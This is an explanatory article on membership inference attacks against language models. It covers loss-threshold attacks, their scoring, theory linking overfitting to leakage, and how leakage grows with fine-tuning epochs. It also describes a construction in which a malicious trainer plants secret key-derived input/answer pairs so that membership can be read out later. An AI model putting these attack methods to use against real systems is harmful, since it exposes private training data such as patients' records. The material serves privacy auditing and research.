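# Overfitting and membership leakage in language models: what validation perplexity does and does not reveal

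## What is membership leakage, and how is overfitting measured in a language model?

A membership inference attack is a procedure for guessing whether a given text was in a model's training data. Texts in the training data are called members, and all other texts are non-members. The model under attack is the target model. Membership leakage is the extent to which the target model's behaviour lets someone make this guess better than chance. Leakage depends on memorization, which is a change in a model's behaviour on a text caused by training on that text.

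Membership leakage tells an attacker that a text they already hold belonged to a particular collection, and the harm depends on the collection. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, gives the example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease, where finding a person's record in the data reveals their diagnosis. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, point to health studies that separate patients with a condition from healthy controls, where anyone who can place a person in the first group learns something private about them. The same concern applies to language models that hospitals tune on patient records. An attacker who could place a person's notes in the training data would learn a good deal about that person if the model was tuned only on the notes of an oncology clinic, but much less if it was tuned on those of every patient of a large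 hospital.

Attackers can also use membership guesses as one step in a larger attack. In training data extraction, they prompt a model for large amounts of text, then use membership guesses to pick out the real training text. Developers run the same procedures on their own models, which is by far the most common way to audit a trained model's privacy, according to *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021).

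### The membership game

To say precisely what "better than chance" means, researchers describe the attack as a game. In the version that Carlini and colleagues use, it runs as follows:

1. A challenger draws a training set from some distribution of examples and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger flips a coin. On heads, the challenger picks an example at random from the training set. On tails, the challenger draws a fresh example from the same distribution, one that is not in the training set.
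3. The challenger hands the example to the attacker and keeps the coin hidden.
4. The attacker, who can query the model and can draw more examples from the distribution, guesses heads or tails.

Yeom and colleagues wrote this for classifiers, but it also applies to language models if "example" means a text. An attacker who guesses blindly is right half the time. They rescale the probability of a correct guess so that blind guessing scores 0 and perfect guessing scores 1, and call the result the membership advantage. It equals twice that probability minus one, which is also the share of members the attacker flags minus the share of non-members flagged. An attacker who flags 50% of members and 30% of non-members is right 60% of the time and has an advantage of 0.2.

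Member and non-member texts must come from the same distribution. Yeom and colleagues show that the text alone then gives no hint about whether it is a member, so any advantage must come from access to the model. If an experimenter took members from one year's news and non-members from another year's, an attacker could win by reading the dates, and the score would measure nothing about the model.

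### Training text, held-out text and epochs

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it by assigning a probability to each possible next word. In practice, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, so that the model assigns higher probability to the tokens that come next in the training text.

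Developers train language models in stages. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, uses enormous amounts of general text, mostly from the web. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller and more specific collection, such as a company's emails or a hospital's records. Jurafsky and Martin cite one large model, Llama 3.1 405B, that was trained on over 15 trillion tokens. The fine-tuning experiments in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) used sets of 10,000 member passages of 128 tokens each. Each set has about 1.3 million tokens, making it more than ten million times smaller than Llama's training text.

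An epoch is one full pass over the training data, so each extra epoch trains the model on every member again. Several epochs are practical when the collection is small, and developers often run them because one may not be enough for the model to learn the style and content of the new text. Ilić and colleagues trained the small model GPT-2 for three epochs.

A model trains on the training set, and developers hold back other text to measure how well the model predicts text it has not trained on. They consult the validation set (some authors call it the development set) repeatedly during development, and many keep a separate test set for a final check. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, say that the held-out text should be of the same kind as the text the model is meant for, and that none of it may slip into the training set, because a model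 gives artificially high probability to sentences it has trained on. This effect makes contamination a problem for anyone evaluating a model, and an attacker can use it as a signal that a text was in the training set.

### Loss and perplexity

The loss of a model on a text is the average negative log-probability per token. For a text $x$ of $T$ tokens and a model with parameters $\theta$,

$$L(x) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}), \qquad \mathrm{PPL}(x) = e^{L(x)}.$$

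Here $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to the actual next token, given all the tokens before it. The logarithm is natural, so the loss is measured in nats. A token with probability one half adds 0.69 nats to the sum, and a token with probability one in a hundred adds 4.6. The second quantity, perplexity, is the exponential of the loss, and lower values are better for both.

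Jurafsky and Martin illustrate perplexity with a language that has only three words, red, green and blue. A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on any text, since there are three equally likely options at every step. A second model gives red a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each. Its perplexity on the text "red red red red blue" is 1.89, although there are still three possible words at every step. Perplexity is in this sense an effective number of choices. In nats, the first model's loss is 1.10 and the second's is 0.64.

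The perplexity of a validation set is the exponential of the average loss over all its tokens. It depends on how the model splits text into tokens, so, as Jurafsky and Martin warn, the perplexities of two models are comparable only if the models share a vocabulary. Measuring overfitting avoids this problem because it only requires comparing one model's perplexity on two sets of text.

### The generalization gap

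A model overfits, in the definition of Yeom and colleagues, when its expected loss on fresh samples is much greater than its expected loss on its own training set. They average this difference over all the training sets that one might have drawn. A developer usually has one model and one training set, and estimates the difference directly:

$$\text{generalization gap} = L_{\text{validation}} - L_{\text{training}}.$$

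The training and validation losses should both be computed with the same finished model. The training loss that software logs during an epoch is a running average taken while the model is still changing, so it can differ noticeably from the finished model's training loss.

Some researchers track the difference in perplexity instead. *LoRA-Leak* (2025), a study of attacks on models fine-tuned with LoRA (an efficient method that trains a small number of added parameters), tracks overfitting this way, measuring perplexity on the fine-tuning and validation sets after each of ten epochs. This does little harm within one model and one dataset, but comparisons across datasets can be badly misleading, as a worked example shows.

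Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on news summaries and, separately, on tweets. Validation perplexity fell from 56.8 to 30.0 on the news and from 200.3 to 84.7 on the tweets. Suppose that each model had a generalization gap of exactly 0.3 nats. (The gap is invented for the illustration; the validation perplexities are real.)

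| | News | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Validation perplexity | 30.0 | 84.7 |
| Validation loss (nats) | 3.40 | 4.44 |
| Training loss, if the gap is 0.3 | 3.10 | 4.14 |
| Training perplexity | 22.2 | 62.7 |
| Difference in perplexity | 7.8 | 22.0 |

Overfitting gaps are better compared in nats than in perplexity points. The tweet model's gap is almost three times the news model's in points, but both models give training text the same advantage over new text. Its per-token probability is higher by a factor of $e^{0.3}$, or about 1.35, on (geometric) average. Equal gaps in points can also correspond to different amounts of overfitting. A difference of 7.8 points on the tweets would be just under 0.1 nats, a third of what the same difference means on the news. A difference in losses is the logarithm of the ratio of the perplexities, and this ratio, unlike the difference in points, carries over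 from easy text to hard text.

Validation perplexity measures how well a model predicts new text, while overfitting is how much better the model predicts its training text than new text. Neither can be calculated from the other alone. For example, two models can both have a validation perplexity of 30 while one has a training perplexity of 29, a gap of 0.03 nats, and the other has a training perplexity of 12, a gap of 0.92 nats. Perplexity on tweets was 200.3 even before any fine-tuning, which indicates that tweets are harder to predict, so the high perplexity on tweets does not mean that the tweet model has overfitted.

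The distinction matters because developers usually watch validation loss. Many, including Ilić and colleagues, save the model at intervals and keep the version with the lowest validation loss. That rule picks the version that predicts new text best, but it doesn't limit the gap between training and validation loss.

### The loss attack and how to score it

Training lowers the loss on members, so a text with unusually low loss is more likely to be a member. The simplest membership inference attack, the loss attack introduced by Yeom and colleagues, therefore classifies a text as a member if the target model's loss on it is below a threshold. NIST describes a common threshold, the average loss of the training examples. The attacker needs the probability the model gives each token, or at least the loss, but no access to the parameters. Wu and Cao (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale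 Models*, list a version that thresholds perplexity. For whole texts it is the same attack, because perplexity rises whenever loss does, so the two rules rank texts identically.

A strict threshold flags fewer texts than a loose one, so results at a single threshold are incomplete. For example, four members might have losses of 2.0, 2.4, 2.9 and 3.5 nats, and four non-members might have losses of 2.2, 3.0, 3.3 and 3.9. A threshold of 2.5 correctly flags two of the four members, a true positive rate (TPR) of 50%, and wrongly flags one of the four non-members, a false positive rate (FPR) of 25%. Lowering the threshold to 2.1 removes the false positive but catches only one member.

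Researchers summarize such trade-offs in two ways. The first is AUC, the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR as the threshold moves. It equals the chance that an attack scores a random member above a random non-member, where for the loss attack a lower loss means a higher score. The example has sixteen pairs of one member and one non-member, and the member has the lower loss in eleven of them, so the AUC is 11/16, or 0.69. Guessing gives 0.5. The second is TPR at 1% FPR, the share of members the attack catches when the threshold is set so that 1% of non-members are false alarms. With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, that allows ten false alarms. If the attack then catches 150 members, its TPR at 1% FPR is 15%, whereas guessing would catch about ten. Carlini and colleagues argue for this second kind of measure because AUC also averages over error rates too high for any practical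 attack.

In *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025) used de-identified data to attack Llemr, an open model that answers questions about patients' hospital records. They measured the loss on the answers in 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from the model's training set and 10,000 from its held-out set. The mean loss was 1.962 nats for members and 2.216 for non-members, a gap of about 0.25. Despite this gap, the loss attack reached an AUC of only 0.539. At 1% FPR its TPR was 1.46%, which means it correctly flagged 146 members and wrongly flagged 100 non-members. The AUC was about the same, 0.540, when they reworded the questions and answers before testing them, as an attacker without the exact text would have to do.

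So the attack did barely better than guessing even with a gap of a quarter of a nat, not far from the 0.3 in the worked example. This is probably because individual losses vary far more than the two averages differ. If member and non-member losses followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.539 would put their averages only about a seventh of a standard deviation apart. The same curves would predict a TPR of 1.4% at 1% FPR, close to the measured figure. This check is rough, since losses cannot fall below zero and are not truly bell-shaped.

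Much of that variation in loss is unrelated to membership. A stock phrase has a low loss under any competent model, and a list of rare drug names has a high one. Attackers can try to correct for this with a reference model, which is a second model that was not trained on the text in question. Its loss estimates how predictable the text is to a model that has not seen it.

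## Why does overfitting reveal what was in the training data?

Nemecek and colleagues' loss attack barely beat guessing despite a gap of a quarter of a nat. How much leakage should a gap of a given size produce? *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) related the success of attacks on classifiers to the difference between training and test accuracy, but noted that overfitting was not the only reason the attacks worked. A year later, Yeom and colleagues formalized the relationship between overfitting and leakage in theorems.

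### When the loss has a ceiling

The theorems connect the membership advantage (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate) to $R_{\text{gen}}$, the generalization gap averaged over possible training sets.

The simplest theorem makes one assumption, that the loss never exceeds some constant $B$. The attacker checks the model's loss $\ell$ on the example and answers "non-member" with probability $\ell/B$. An example at the ceiling always gets that answer, and an example with zero loss never does. The attacker therefore flags members at a rate of $1 - L_{\text{training}}/B$ and fresh examples at a rate of $1 - L_{\text{fresh}}/B$, where each $L$ is an expected loss. Subtracting one rate from the other leaves

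$$\text{advantage} = \frac{L_{\text{fresh}} - L_{\text{training}}}{B} = \frac{R_{\text{gen}}}{B}.$$

If a classifier's loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, then $B = 1$. If it gets 95% of training examples and 80% of new ones right, the advantage is exactly 0.15. The attacker then guesses correctly 57.5% of the time, by the formula $(R_{\text{gen}}/B + 1)/2$ in *Bounding Membership Inference* (2022). So for losses of this kind, overfitting is sufficient for leakage. This attack answers partly at random, and a cleverer attacker may do better.

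Yeom and colleagues also treat regression models, which predict a number. They assume that the model's errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviation $\sigma_S$ on training examples and a larger $\sigma_D$ on fresh ones. An attacker who knows both values calls an example a member when the error is small enough that the training curve is the higher of the two. With $r = \sigma_D/\sigma_S$ as the measure of overfitting,

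$$\text{advantage} = \operatorname{erf}\!\left(r\sqrt{\frac{\ln r}{r^2-1}}\right) - \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln r}{r^2-1}}\right),$$

where $\operatorname{erf}(x/\sqrt{2})$ is the probability that a normal variable lies within $x$ standard deviations of its mean. The advantage approaches 0 as $r$ approaches 1. It is about 0.05 when fresh errors are 10% wider than training errors and 0.32 when they are twice as wide. In experiments on linear regressions and decision trees, the formula matched the measured advantage when the attacker knew both values. Attackers who knew only $\sigma_S$, and used it as their cutoff, did much better than the theory predicted for them, because real training errors bunched more tightly around zero than a bell curve allows.

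### Losses without a ceiling

A language model's loss has no upper bound $B$ to divide by, because the negative logarithm of a token's probability grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Yeom and colleagues had the same problem with image classifiers trained on log-probability losses, but still tried a threshold attack, which flagged any image whose loss was below the average training loss. The attack flagged more than 99% of members. The share of flagged images that were members was 50.5% for handwritten digits (MNIST), barely better than guessing, but 69.4% for photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10) and 87.4% for photographs in a hundred (CIFAR-100).

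One fix is to cap the loss. A cap of 10 nats per token corresponds to a perplexity of about 22,000, which few real texts would reach. For the gap of 0.254 nats on the hospital records, the theorem then guarantees an advantage of about 0.025, or 51.3% correct guesses. The bell curves that fit the measured AUC of 0.539 would give an advantage of about 0.055 at the best threshold, so the guarantee is valid but loose.

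In *Bounding Information Leakage in Machine Learning*, Del Grosso, Pichler and colleagues (2021) replace the ceiling on losses with the assumption that very high losses are exponentially rare. Their guarantee is proportional to the gap divided by a chosen cutoff, minus a correction for losses above the cutoff. As the cutoff rises, the correction shrinks exponentially while the main term shrinks only in inverse proportion to the cutoff, so a high enough cutoff always gives a positive guarantee.

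Without such an assumption, one fresh text in a thousand with an extremely high loss could produce the whole gap, and the attacker would gain an advantage of at most 0.001. At the other extreme, Aubinais, Gassiat and Piantanida (2023), in *Fundamental Limits of Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, proved that a loss-based attack on a regression model can be almost perfect when training drives the loss on members close to zero.

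### Signal and noise

Guaranteed minimums are a poor forecast of how well an attack will actually do. A simple model of the losses is more useful. Suppose non-member losses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, and member losses follow the same curve shifted down by $d$, which is the generalization gap. Draw a random member with loss $X$ and a random non-member with loss $Y$. The loss attack ranks the pair correctly when $Y - X$ is positive. This difference has mean $d$ and, because the variances of independent quantities add, standard deviation $s\sqrt{2}$. Therefore

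$$\text{AUC} = \Pr(Y - X > 0) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{s\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The same assumptions give a TPR at 1% FPR of $\Phi(d/s - 2.33)$. For a spread of $s = 0.5$ nats:

| Gap $d$ (nats) | $d/s$ | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 1.7% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 3.4% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.76 | 9.2% |
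| 1.0 | 2 | 0.92 | 37% |

The success of the loss attack depends only on the ratio $d/s$, where $d$ is the generalization gap and $s$ is the spread of losses across texts. Most of that spread comes from natural variation in how predictable texts are. A gap of 0.1 nats raises the probability of each token in a member text by about 10%, but it is hard to detect when texts differ by half a nat for unrelated reasons. On the hospital records, a gap of 0.254 and an AUC of 0.539 together imply a spread of about 1.8 nats. A developer therefore cannot predict how well the attack will work from the gap alone, and also needs the spread, which takes no extra computation once the individual losses are known.

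Dodd, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models*, derive the same formula for AUC and split the noise into two parts:

$$s^2 = s_{\text{within}}^2 + s_{\text{between}}^2.$$

The within-text part is how much one text's loss varies between training runs, and the between-text part is how much difficulty varies between texts. Suppose the within-text standard deviation is 0.1 nats and the between-text one is 0.49, which makes $s$ about 0.5. If an attacker knew how difficult each text was, only the within-text variation would remain, and the same gap of 0.1 nats would give an AUC of 0.76 instead of 0.56. Attacks that use a reference model try to achieve this improvement.

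Dodd and colleagues tested whether member and non-member losses follow normal curves that differ only by a shift. They trained five GPT-2 models, with 10 million to about 1 billion parameters, on roughly half a million web texts. They then fitted a normal curve to the member losses, shifted it, and compared it with the non-member losses. They measured misfit as the largest vertical distance between the two cumulative curves, which runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1. The misfit was between 0.047 and 0.068 for the language models and between 0.35 and 0.89 for 37 image classifiers. The image classifiers fit worse because non-member images have a long tail of high losses that training largely removes for members. The normal model therefore describes whole-text losses fairly well in these language models, but describes losses in image classifiers poorly.

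Describing the difference between members and non-members as a pure shift in the average is less accurate for finer measurements. Ilić and colleagues looked at tokens that a model predicted wrongly and measured how much training had changed their probability. The average change was larger for members than for non-members at every level of text difficulty. After the researchers subtracted this difference, the two distributions still had different shapes, with members overrepresented among the largest changes. The strongest evidence of membership in this setting is therefore in the tail of the distribution, which a pure shift does not account for.

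A long tail of loss changes can also mislead an attacker. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. Across more than 260,000 token comparisons, rare extreme values dominated the changes in loss, but the tokens whose loss fell most did so about equally in members and non-members. Those drops reflected adaptation to the subject matter, so they added noise to the average and did little to distinguish members from non-members.

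### Leakage without overfitting

A generalization gap implies leakage, but a model without a gap can still leak membership. Del Grosso and colleagues show that the best possible attacker's advantage equals the total variation distance between the distribution of model and example pairs when the example is a member of the training set and the distribution when it is not. This distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The generalization gap measures only the difference in average loss between the two distributions, which can be zero even when they are easy to tell apart.

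Yeom and colleagues prove this by constructing a training algorithm whose models generalize well but still reveal which examples they were trained on. The trainer and the attacker share secret keys. For each training example $x$ and each key, the trainer computes a random-looking input $F(x)$ and a random-looking answer $G(x)$, and plants this pair in the training data. To test whether $x$ was a member, the attacker computes the same inputs, feeds them to the model, and checks whether it gives the planted answers. The model behaves on ordinary inputs almost as it would have without the planted pairs, because ordinary inputs almost never coincide with planted ones. The attacker errs mainly when a model that never trained on $x$ gives all the planted answers by chance. With ten possible answers and three keys, that would happen about one time in a thousand.

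They tested the construction on image classifiers with three keys. It lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 4.7 percentage points. In networks above a modest size, the attack's advantage was at least 0.9 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 0.98 on CIFAR-100. The gap between training and test accuracy was under 2 points for the larger MNIST networks and at least 80 points for the CIFAR-100 networks, so the attack worked about equally well with almost no overfitting and with a lot. The trainer of a language model could presumably do the same by planting a nonsense prompt and a code word for every member text.

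Del Grosso and colleagues give an example that needs no planted codes or secret keys, though it is just as artificial. Their model returns exactly the right number for every training example and is off by about $D$ on everything else. The gap is $D$, which can be as small as one likes, yet an attacker who checks whether the loss is exactly zero is always right. In terms of the normal model, the signal and the noise have shrunk together.

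*Parameters or Privacy* (Tan, Mason and colleagues, 2022) gives a more natural case, in which the attacker sees a linear regression model's prediction but not the true answer. Predictions for members and non-members have the same average but different spreads. A model with far more parameters than training examples reproduces the memorized answers in full, while its predictions for new inputs shrink towards zero. The best attacker's advantage approaches 1 as parameters are added, even though very large models can still predict new data well.

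Differences in model size also complicate comparisons between models. In *Membership Inference Attacks and Generalization*, Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2022) attacked image classifiers of several sizes. Across all the models, attacks were more accurate when the gap between training and test accuracy was larger, but within each of two clusters of similar architectures the trend reversed. Going from the smallest gap to the largest appeared to add 47 percentage points to attack accuracy, but the estimate fell to 30 when they compared models with the same number of parameters. The gap still had a large effect, but a developer who uses it to rank dissimilar models by leakage may get the order wrong.

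### What an average can hide

Even an accurate gap doesn't show how the memorization is distributed. Suppose training lowered the loss on ten of 10,000 members by 2 nats and didn't affect the rest. The average gap would be 0.002 nats, which would be indistinguishable from zero in the table above. A tiny, harmless shift in the loss on every text could produce the same gap.

Carlini and colleagues make the same point with two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time about anyone. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first does real damage, all of it to the 0.1% of people it identifies.

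The loss attack is badly suited to finding those few. Suppose non-member losses average 3.4 nats with a standard deviation of 0.5. If one of the ten memorized texts is of average difficulty, its loss drops to 1.4, and only about 3 non-members in 100,000 score that low. But the loss of a difficult text might drop from 4.4 to 2.4, which is still within the range of easy non-members, so an attack set to 1% FPR misses it. Carlini and colleagues saw this failure in a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92% test accuracy. The loss attack was right 60% of the time overall, but at an FPR of 0.1% it identified no members. Only 48% of the images with the lowest 1% of losses were members, and none of those with the highest 1% were. The attack could therefore confidently identify only images that were absent from the training data, which is rarely what an attacker wants.

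Attacks that compare a model's behaviour on each record with what would be expected for that record can find exposed members even when the model overfits little and its trainer isn't malicious. In *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models*, Long, Bindschaedler and colleagues (2018) searched 20,000 MNIST images for outliers and found 16 whose membership they could infer with 93% precision in about three quarters of the models they attacked. Querying one record from a census dataset never revealed its membership, but querying related records did in some models. They attribute the leakage to unique influence, meaning that a record is exposed when including it changes the model's outputs in a way that no other record would.

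*Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that the most exposed examples in classifiers that generalized well were often outliers within their category, noisy, or hard to classify. Both studies used images and tables, so they are only indirect evidence about text, but the same mechanism plausibly applies. A routine discharge note resembles thousands of others, and a model would predict it nearly as well without having trained on it. The note of a patient with an unusual history has no close equivalents, so if the model predicts its details well, it probably learned them from that note.

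## How does leakage grow from epoch to epoch during fine-tuning?

A model fits the details of an unusual patient's note more closely each time it trains on the note, so leakage from a fine-tuned model depends heavily on the number of epochs.

### One run, pass by pass

Before fine-tuning starts, members and held-out texts from the same source should have about the same average loss, because the model has not yet trained on either. Let $M$ be the average drop in loss on members since that starting point, and $G$ the average drop on held-out texts. If the two sets started level, then

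$$L_{\text{validation}} - L_{\text{training}} = M - G.$$

Early in the run, much of what the model learns is shared across the whole collection, such as format, vocabulary and subject matter, so $M$ and $G$ rise together and validation loss falls. The model exhausts these shared patterns first. By the third or fourth epoch, most of what remains to learn is specific to individual texts, so $M$ keeps growing while $G$ stalls. Eventually $G$ shrinks, because the model has become confident in continuations that are right only for the members. Validation loss then rises while training loss keeps falling.

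The arithmetic of training pushes in this direction. As Ilić and colleagues show, each step on a text raises the model's raw score $z$ for the correct next token in proportion to how much probability that token still lacks:

$$-\frac{\partial L_t}{\partial z_{x_t}} = 1 - p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $L_t$ is the loss on token $t$. A token that already has a probability of 0.95 gets a push of 0.05, and one at 0.1 gets a push of 0.9. The strongest pushes therefore go to tokens the model still predicts badly, and only members receive them directly. In a GPT-2 model tuned on Wikipedia text, fine-tuning moved the correct token up the model's ranking at 69% of the wrongly predicted positions in members and 52% of those in non-members. At correctly predicted positions the figures were 32% and 28%. The 52% reflects general learning, and the extra 17 points are the mark of training on the text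 itself.

*Membership Inference Attacks on Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (Shailesh K, 2026) reports results from an early and a late stage for a 0.6-billion-parameter model that generates text by filling in masked tokens. After five epochs on 1,000 texts of computer code, $M$ was 2.75 nats. $G$ was between 1.39 and 2.12 nats across the six kinds of text tested, so at least half of the improvement on code carried over to new code. After fifteen epochs on 300 such texts, $M$ was 4.63 nats and $G$ was −0.13. The model had improved only on the training texts and predicted new code slightly worse than before fine-tuning.

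### What attackers gain with each epoch

*LoRA-Leak* follows this process over ten epochs for three models: GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2 7B. Its authors tuned each model with LoRA on news articles (AG News), chatbot conversations (OAsst) and medical exam questions (MedQA), using 8,000 to 10,000 texts per dataset. After every epoch they ran a battery of attacks on 512 members and 512 non-members. Validation loss fell and then rose, the gap widened, and the attacks improved along with it. These were the best AUCs after three epochs:

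| | AG News | OAsst | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.603 | 0.546 | 0.592 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.721 | 0.643 | 0.686 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.765 | 0.721 | 0.775 |

By the tenth epoch the best AUC was close to 1.0, especially for Llama-2. Almost any attack works on such a model, so *LoRA-Leak* compares attacks at three epochs, when validation loss is still relatively low. It also notes that an earlier attack got its good results on models trained for ten epochs. Readers can tell little about how good an attack is from its AUC unless they also know the number of epochs.

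*LoRA-Leak* describes its gap as a difference in perplexity, but its formula for perplexity is the mean loss, without the exponential. Its validation figures for Llama-2 after three epochs are 1.098, 1.041 and 0.950, and the last cannot be a perplexity because perplexity is never below 1. Exponentiating them gives perplexities of about 3.0, 2.8 and 2.6. The published figures therefore cannot be compared directly with perplexities from other experiments, although the gaps are already in nats.

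Leakage can appear much sooner when training updates all the parameters. Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned all of GPT-2 XL's parameters on XSum, a collection of BBC news articles, and attacked the model after each of three epochs using their EZ score. For the tokens that the tuned model predicts wrongly, this score is the total increase in log-probability from fine-tuning divided by the total decrease. The AUC was 0.895 after one epoch and 0.957 after three, and the generalization gap also grew with each epoch.

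The change in AUC looks modest, but the TPR at 1% FPR rose from 54.1% after one epoch to 90.2% after three, in a test with 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. Members that the attack missed at this threshold outscored a random non-member about 77% of the time after one epoch, but only about 60% of the time after three. The tenth of members still missed after three epochs were therefore hard to tell from non-members.

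In the same setup, Ilić and colleagues examined missed members at a looser threshold (10% FPR) and found that these tended to be long articles on which the tuned model did worse than the original. More training on a collection therefore doesn't improve the prediction of every text in it.

Leakage can also grow very slowly. Mishra, Boutet and Magnana (2025), in *The Model's Language Matters*, trained classifiers based on BERT, an older type of language model, to sort medical sentences by length. They used 10,000 sentences and tested English, Spanish, French and Italian separately. The classifiers' confidence on members and non-members overlapped heavily during the first five epochs and was more clearly separated by epoch 30. Even then, attack accuracy was only 0.59 for English and 0.50 for French. Sorting sentences by length doesn't require storing much of their wording, which probably explains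 why thirty epochs leaked less than a single epoch did in GPT-2 XL. The differences between languages are hard to interpret because each language had its own pretrained model.

### More training or more repetition?

Extra epochs on a fixed collection increase both total training and the number of times the model trains on each text. Shailesh K's two runs on code happen to separate these two quantities. The first made five passes over 1,000 texts, or 5,000 texts in total counting repeats, and the second made fifteen passes over 300 texts, or 4,500. The second run used each text three times as often, with slightly less total training.

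The attack used a classifier with access to the model's internals, trained on texts labeled as members or non-members. These conditions favor the attacker, but they were the same for both runs. The AUC was 0.801 in the first run and 0.989 in the second, and TPR at 1% FPR rose from 15.9% to 88.9%. A pretraining experiment in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) had a similar result, with an AUC of 0.620 after one pass over a dataset and 0.744 after two passes over half of it. So leakage can grow with repetition even when the total amount of training does not. But when total training is fixed, more passes over each text also means fewer texts, and neither experiment separates the two effects.

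Shailesh K nonetheless describes the ease of telling members from non-members as "non-monotone" in the number of epochs, with five as the best setting. This seems to refer to one of the comparison attacks, which collapsed on the fifteen-epoch model. The classifier itself did far better on code at fifteen epochs than at five, so these results do not show that heavy overfitting makes members harder to detect.

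### Does the gap itself set the leakage?

In all these runs, the loss gap and the leakage rise together. Researchers have since measured this relationship in 375 attack evaluations that combined five attacks, five fine-tuning methods, three model sizes (1, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters) and five epochs. The correlation between the loss gap and attack success ranged from 0.838 to 0.996, depending on the attack. These strong correlations suggest that developers could use the gap, which many already monitor, as a warning sign of leakage without running any attacks.

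The correlation between the train-validation gap and leakage across epochs is weak evidence that the gap determines leakage, because any two quantities that grow steadily over a run will correlate. Epoch number would predict leakage nearly as well.

The normal model of losses shows how much a high correlation can conceal. Suppose two fine-tuning runs have exactly the same gap after each of five epochs, but the losses of individual texts have a standard deviation of 0.5 nats in one dataset and 1.0 in the other. The AUCs would then be:

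| Epoch | Gap (nats) | AUC, spread 0.5 | AUC, spread 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.64 |

Within each run, the correlation between gap and AUC is above 0.99. With the two runs pooled, it is still 0.80, not far below the lowest value in the real evaluations. But a gap of 0.5 nats corresponds to an AUC of 0.76 in one run and 0.64 in the other.

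The 375 evaluations are better evidence than a single run because they include models that trained for the same number of epochs but differed in method and size. A correlation of 0.996 leaves almost none of the variation unexplained under those conditions, while one of 0.838 leaves about 30% unexplained. A natural check would be to compute the correlation separately at each epoch. If it stayed high among models that had all trained for three epochs, for example, the shared upward trend could not be the cause.

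There is evidence that the relationship between the gap and leakage differs between datasets. After three epochs, *LoRA-Leak* reports that Llama-2 had a gap of 0.059 nats and a best AUC of 0.765 on AG News, 0.021 and 0.775 on MedQA, and 0.007 and 0.721 on OAsst. MedQA leaked slightly more than AG News, although its gap was only about a third as large.

### Same epochs, different leakage

Other experiments fix the number of epochs and vary another part of the training. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models*, tuned Llama-2 7B for fifteen epochs by five methods. Two of them, LoRA and head tuning (which trains only the final output layer), change the model's computation directly. The other three freeze every original parameter and train a short string of artificial input tokens, or similar vectors, that steer the model.

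With LoRA and head tuning, validation perplexity fell for a few epochs and then rose, while the loss attack's AUC climbed throughout. With the prompt-based methods, validation perplexity fell gradually and never rose, and the AUC stayed roughly flat. After five epochs on Wikipedia text, head tuning had a validation perplexity of 9.0 and an AUC of 0.889. P-tuning, a prompt-based method, had a lower perplexity of 7.6 and an AUC of 0.487, no better than guessing. So repeated passes over the training data do not expose members if the tuning method has little capacity to store them.

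The trends in this experiment are more reliable than the exact levels. Hou and colleagues took non-members from each dataset's official test set instead of splitting one pool at random, so members and non-members may differ slightly in difficulty. Their LoRA results also vary between tables, with AUCs of 0.787 and 0.552 for what appears to be the same setup on Wikipedia text. A fixed difference in difficulty could shift a curve up or down, but it is unlikely to make one method's curve climb while another's stays flat.

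Ilić and colleagues made a similar comparison on XSum with up to three epochs of training, this time between LoRA and full fine-tuning. They tested 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, all 128 tokens long, with the EZ score:

| Model | Full fine-tuning: AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | LoRA: AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 0.993 | 82.6% | 0.553 | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 0.998 | 98.6% | 0.835 | 7.7% |
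| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 0.999 | 99.0% | 0.840 | 17.6% |

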